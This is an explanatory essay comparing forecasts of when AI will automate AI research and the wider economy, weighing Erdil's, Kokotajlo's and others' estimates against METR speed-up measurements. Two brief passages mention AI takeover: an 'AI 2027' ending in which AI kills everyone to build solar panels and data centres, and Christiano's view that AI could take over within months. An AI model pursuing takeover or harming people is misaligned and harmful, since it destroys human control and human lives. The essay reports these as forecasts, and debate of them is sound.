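They disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's at over 50. In the conversation, Erdil gives a range of 10 to 20 per cent for the next three years. Both men accept that the difference isn't huge and that either figure is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

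Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that AI would keep improving itself long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. AI would have to raise its efficiency by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and of data not generated by AI. That might fit ten years of progress into six months. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings of efficiency, so an improvement of five orders would take nearly 17 doublings, and new ideas would have to keep coming quickly enough throughout.

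Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate the whole AI research process in 2027, though he says it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, would disappear fairly quickly because AI researchers would be working on them.

METR's finding of a doubled pace can't settle this, because ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. The AI Futures Project uses figures of 1.2 for AI's contribution in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. AI will make progress 20 times as fast by about March 2028 if the extra speed keeps multiplying at that rate, but not until about 2045 if it keeps adding 0.5 every six months. Both curves fit the two estimates, neither of which is precise.

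This part of the dispute is entirely about software. Neither man's argument depends on whether a robot can climb stairs.

Patel's own forecast is closer to the earlier of his guests' dates. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has long argued that models' inability to learn on the job limits how useful they are.

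### Full automation and the wider economy

Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation. If that means every job, as the phrase suggests, it includes nursing, farming and construction. A SAR only has to replace the researchers at an AI company. Erdil could accept that a SAR will arrive in 2028 and still keep his 2040 median, if he thought building robots and factories would take another twelve years.

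Erdil is surprisingly optimistic about robots, however. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots in 2026 were still several times slower at such tasks. His date is late apparently because he expects a long gap between a robot that folds shirts and an economy that needs no workers.

He also predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online shop for computer games. This needs no body but is much harder than solving the small puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. Some games take a person dozens of hours to finish, move in real time and require players to remember what happened long before. To beat them all, an AI would need quick reactions and some way to make up for the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

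Erdil has moved closer to Kokotajlo since 2025. That year he appeared on Patel's podcast with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. According to the episode's description, reproduced in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the pair expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't think an intelligence explosion, a sudden leap in AI software, was plausible. They did expect the economy to eventually double every year or two, helped by more hardware and many other inventions besides better AI.

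We know less about how far the two disagree on physical work. One ending of *AI 2027* has AI killing everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, which would take an enormous amount of construction. That ending is one imagined outcome, not a median forecast, but it suggests Kokotajlo thinks software could get robots and factories built much faster than Erdil thinks it could.

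### Other views of the dispute

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, is at least as worried as Kokotajlo. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano sees a possibility of AI taking over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Because this is a possibility rather than a median, it doesn't contradict Erdil's estimate as directly as it may seem to. thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that others should have changed their minds months earlier.

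Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, revised his view before any of this evidence existed. In 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That May he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. That range, 2028 to 2043, includes Erdil's median and begins just after Kokotajlo's.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the framing of this debate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Companies have to turn a new method into a product, and other organisations then have to learn to use it safely. Their argument is mostly about the economy, and it could be correct even if software surpassed every expert in 2027.

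Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system's win in the Metaculus Cup is slight evidence against the forecasting claim. AI's success at raising donations is weaker evidence against the persuasion claim, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

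Naam's criticism bears more directly on the AI Futures Project's dates. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than a hundred. If that length doubled every four months, closing a hundredfold gap would take a little over two years. That would move the forecast from 2027 to 2029 or 2030, still a decade before Erdil's date. For a much longer delay, progress would also have to be slower, and Naam argues that OpenAI's records show slower growth.

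### What could happen in 2027

If AI companies at the end of 2027 still depend on people to choose and interpret their experiments, that will count against the AI Futures Project's forecast. Half of the filtered model's simulations reach SAR by February, which allows an earlier check. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has reached SAR, though. SAR is defined by what a company would choose if it had to, and a company might keep its researchers for legal or safety reasons after it could manage without them.

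The forecast also has a condition that could excuse a miss. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If the companies pause for three months and SAR doesn't arrive, the team could say the condition wasn't met. The prediction would be easier to judge if the team said now how long a pause must be to count as substantial.

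Measuring AI's contribution to progress again would help. If the growth between May and November 2026 keeps multiplying, the speed-up will be about 3.5 by May 2027 and nearly 10 by November. If it continues in a straight line, the figures will be 2.2 and 2.7. METR's margin of error is probably too wide to separate the two forecasts in May, but METR should be able to tell 10 from 2.7 in November.

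A year without an intelligence explosion would be only modest evidence for Erdil's view. If Kokotajlo gave an explosion in 2027 a 50 per cent chance and Erdil gave it 5 per cent, an explosion that year would favour Kokotajlo's view by ten to one, but its absence would favour Erdil's by only about two to one (95 per cent against 50). Research that kept accelerating without extra chips would count most strongly against Erdil.

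Erdil also made predictions for 2027. If robots still fold laundry slowly that year and AI gets stuck halfway through long video games, he will have been too optimistic about the near future, and 2040 might be too early.
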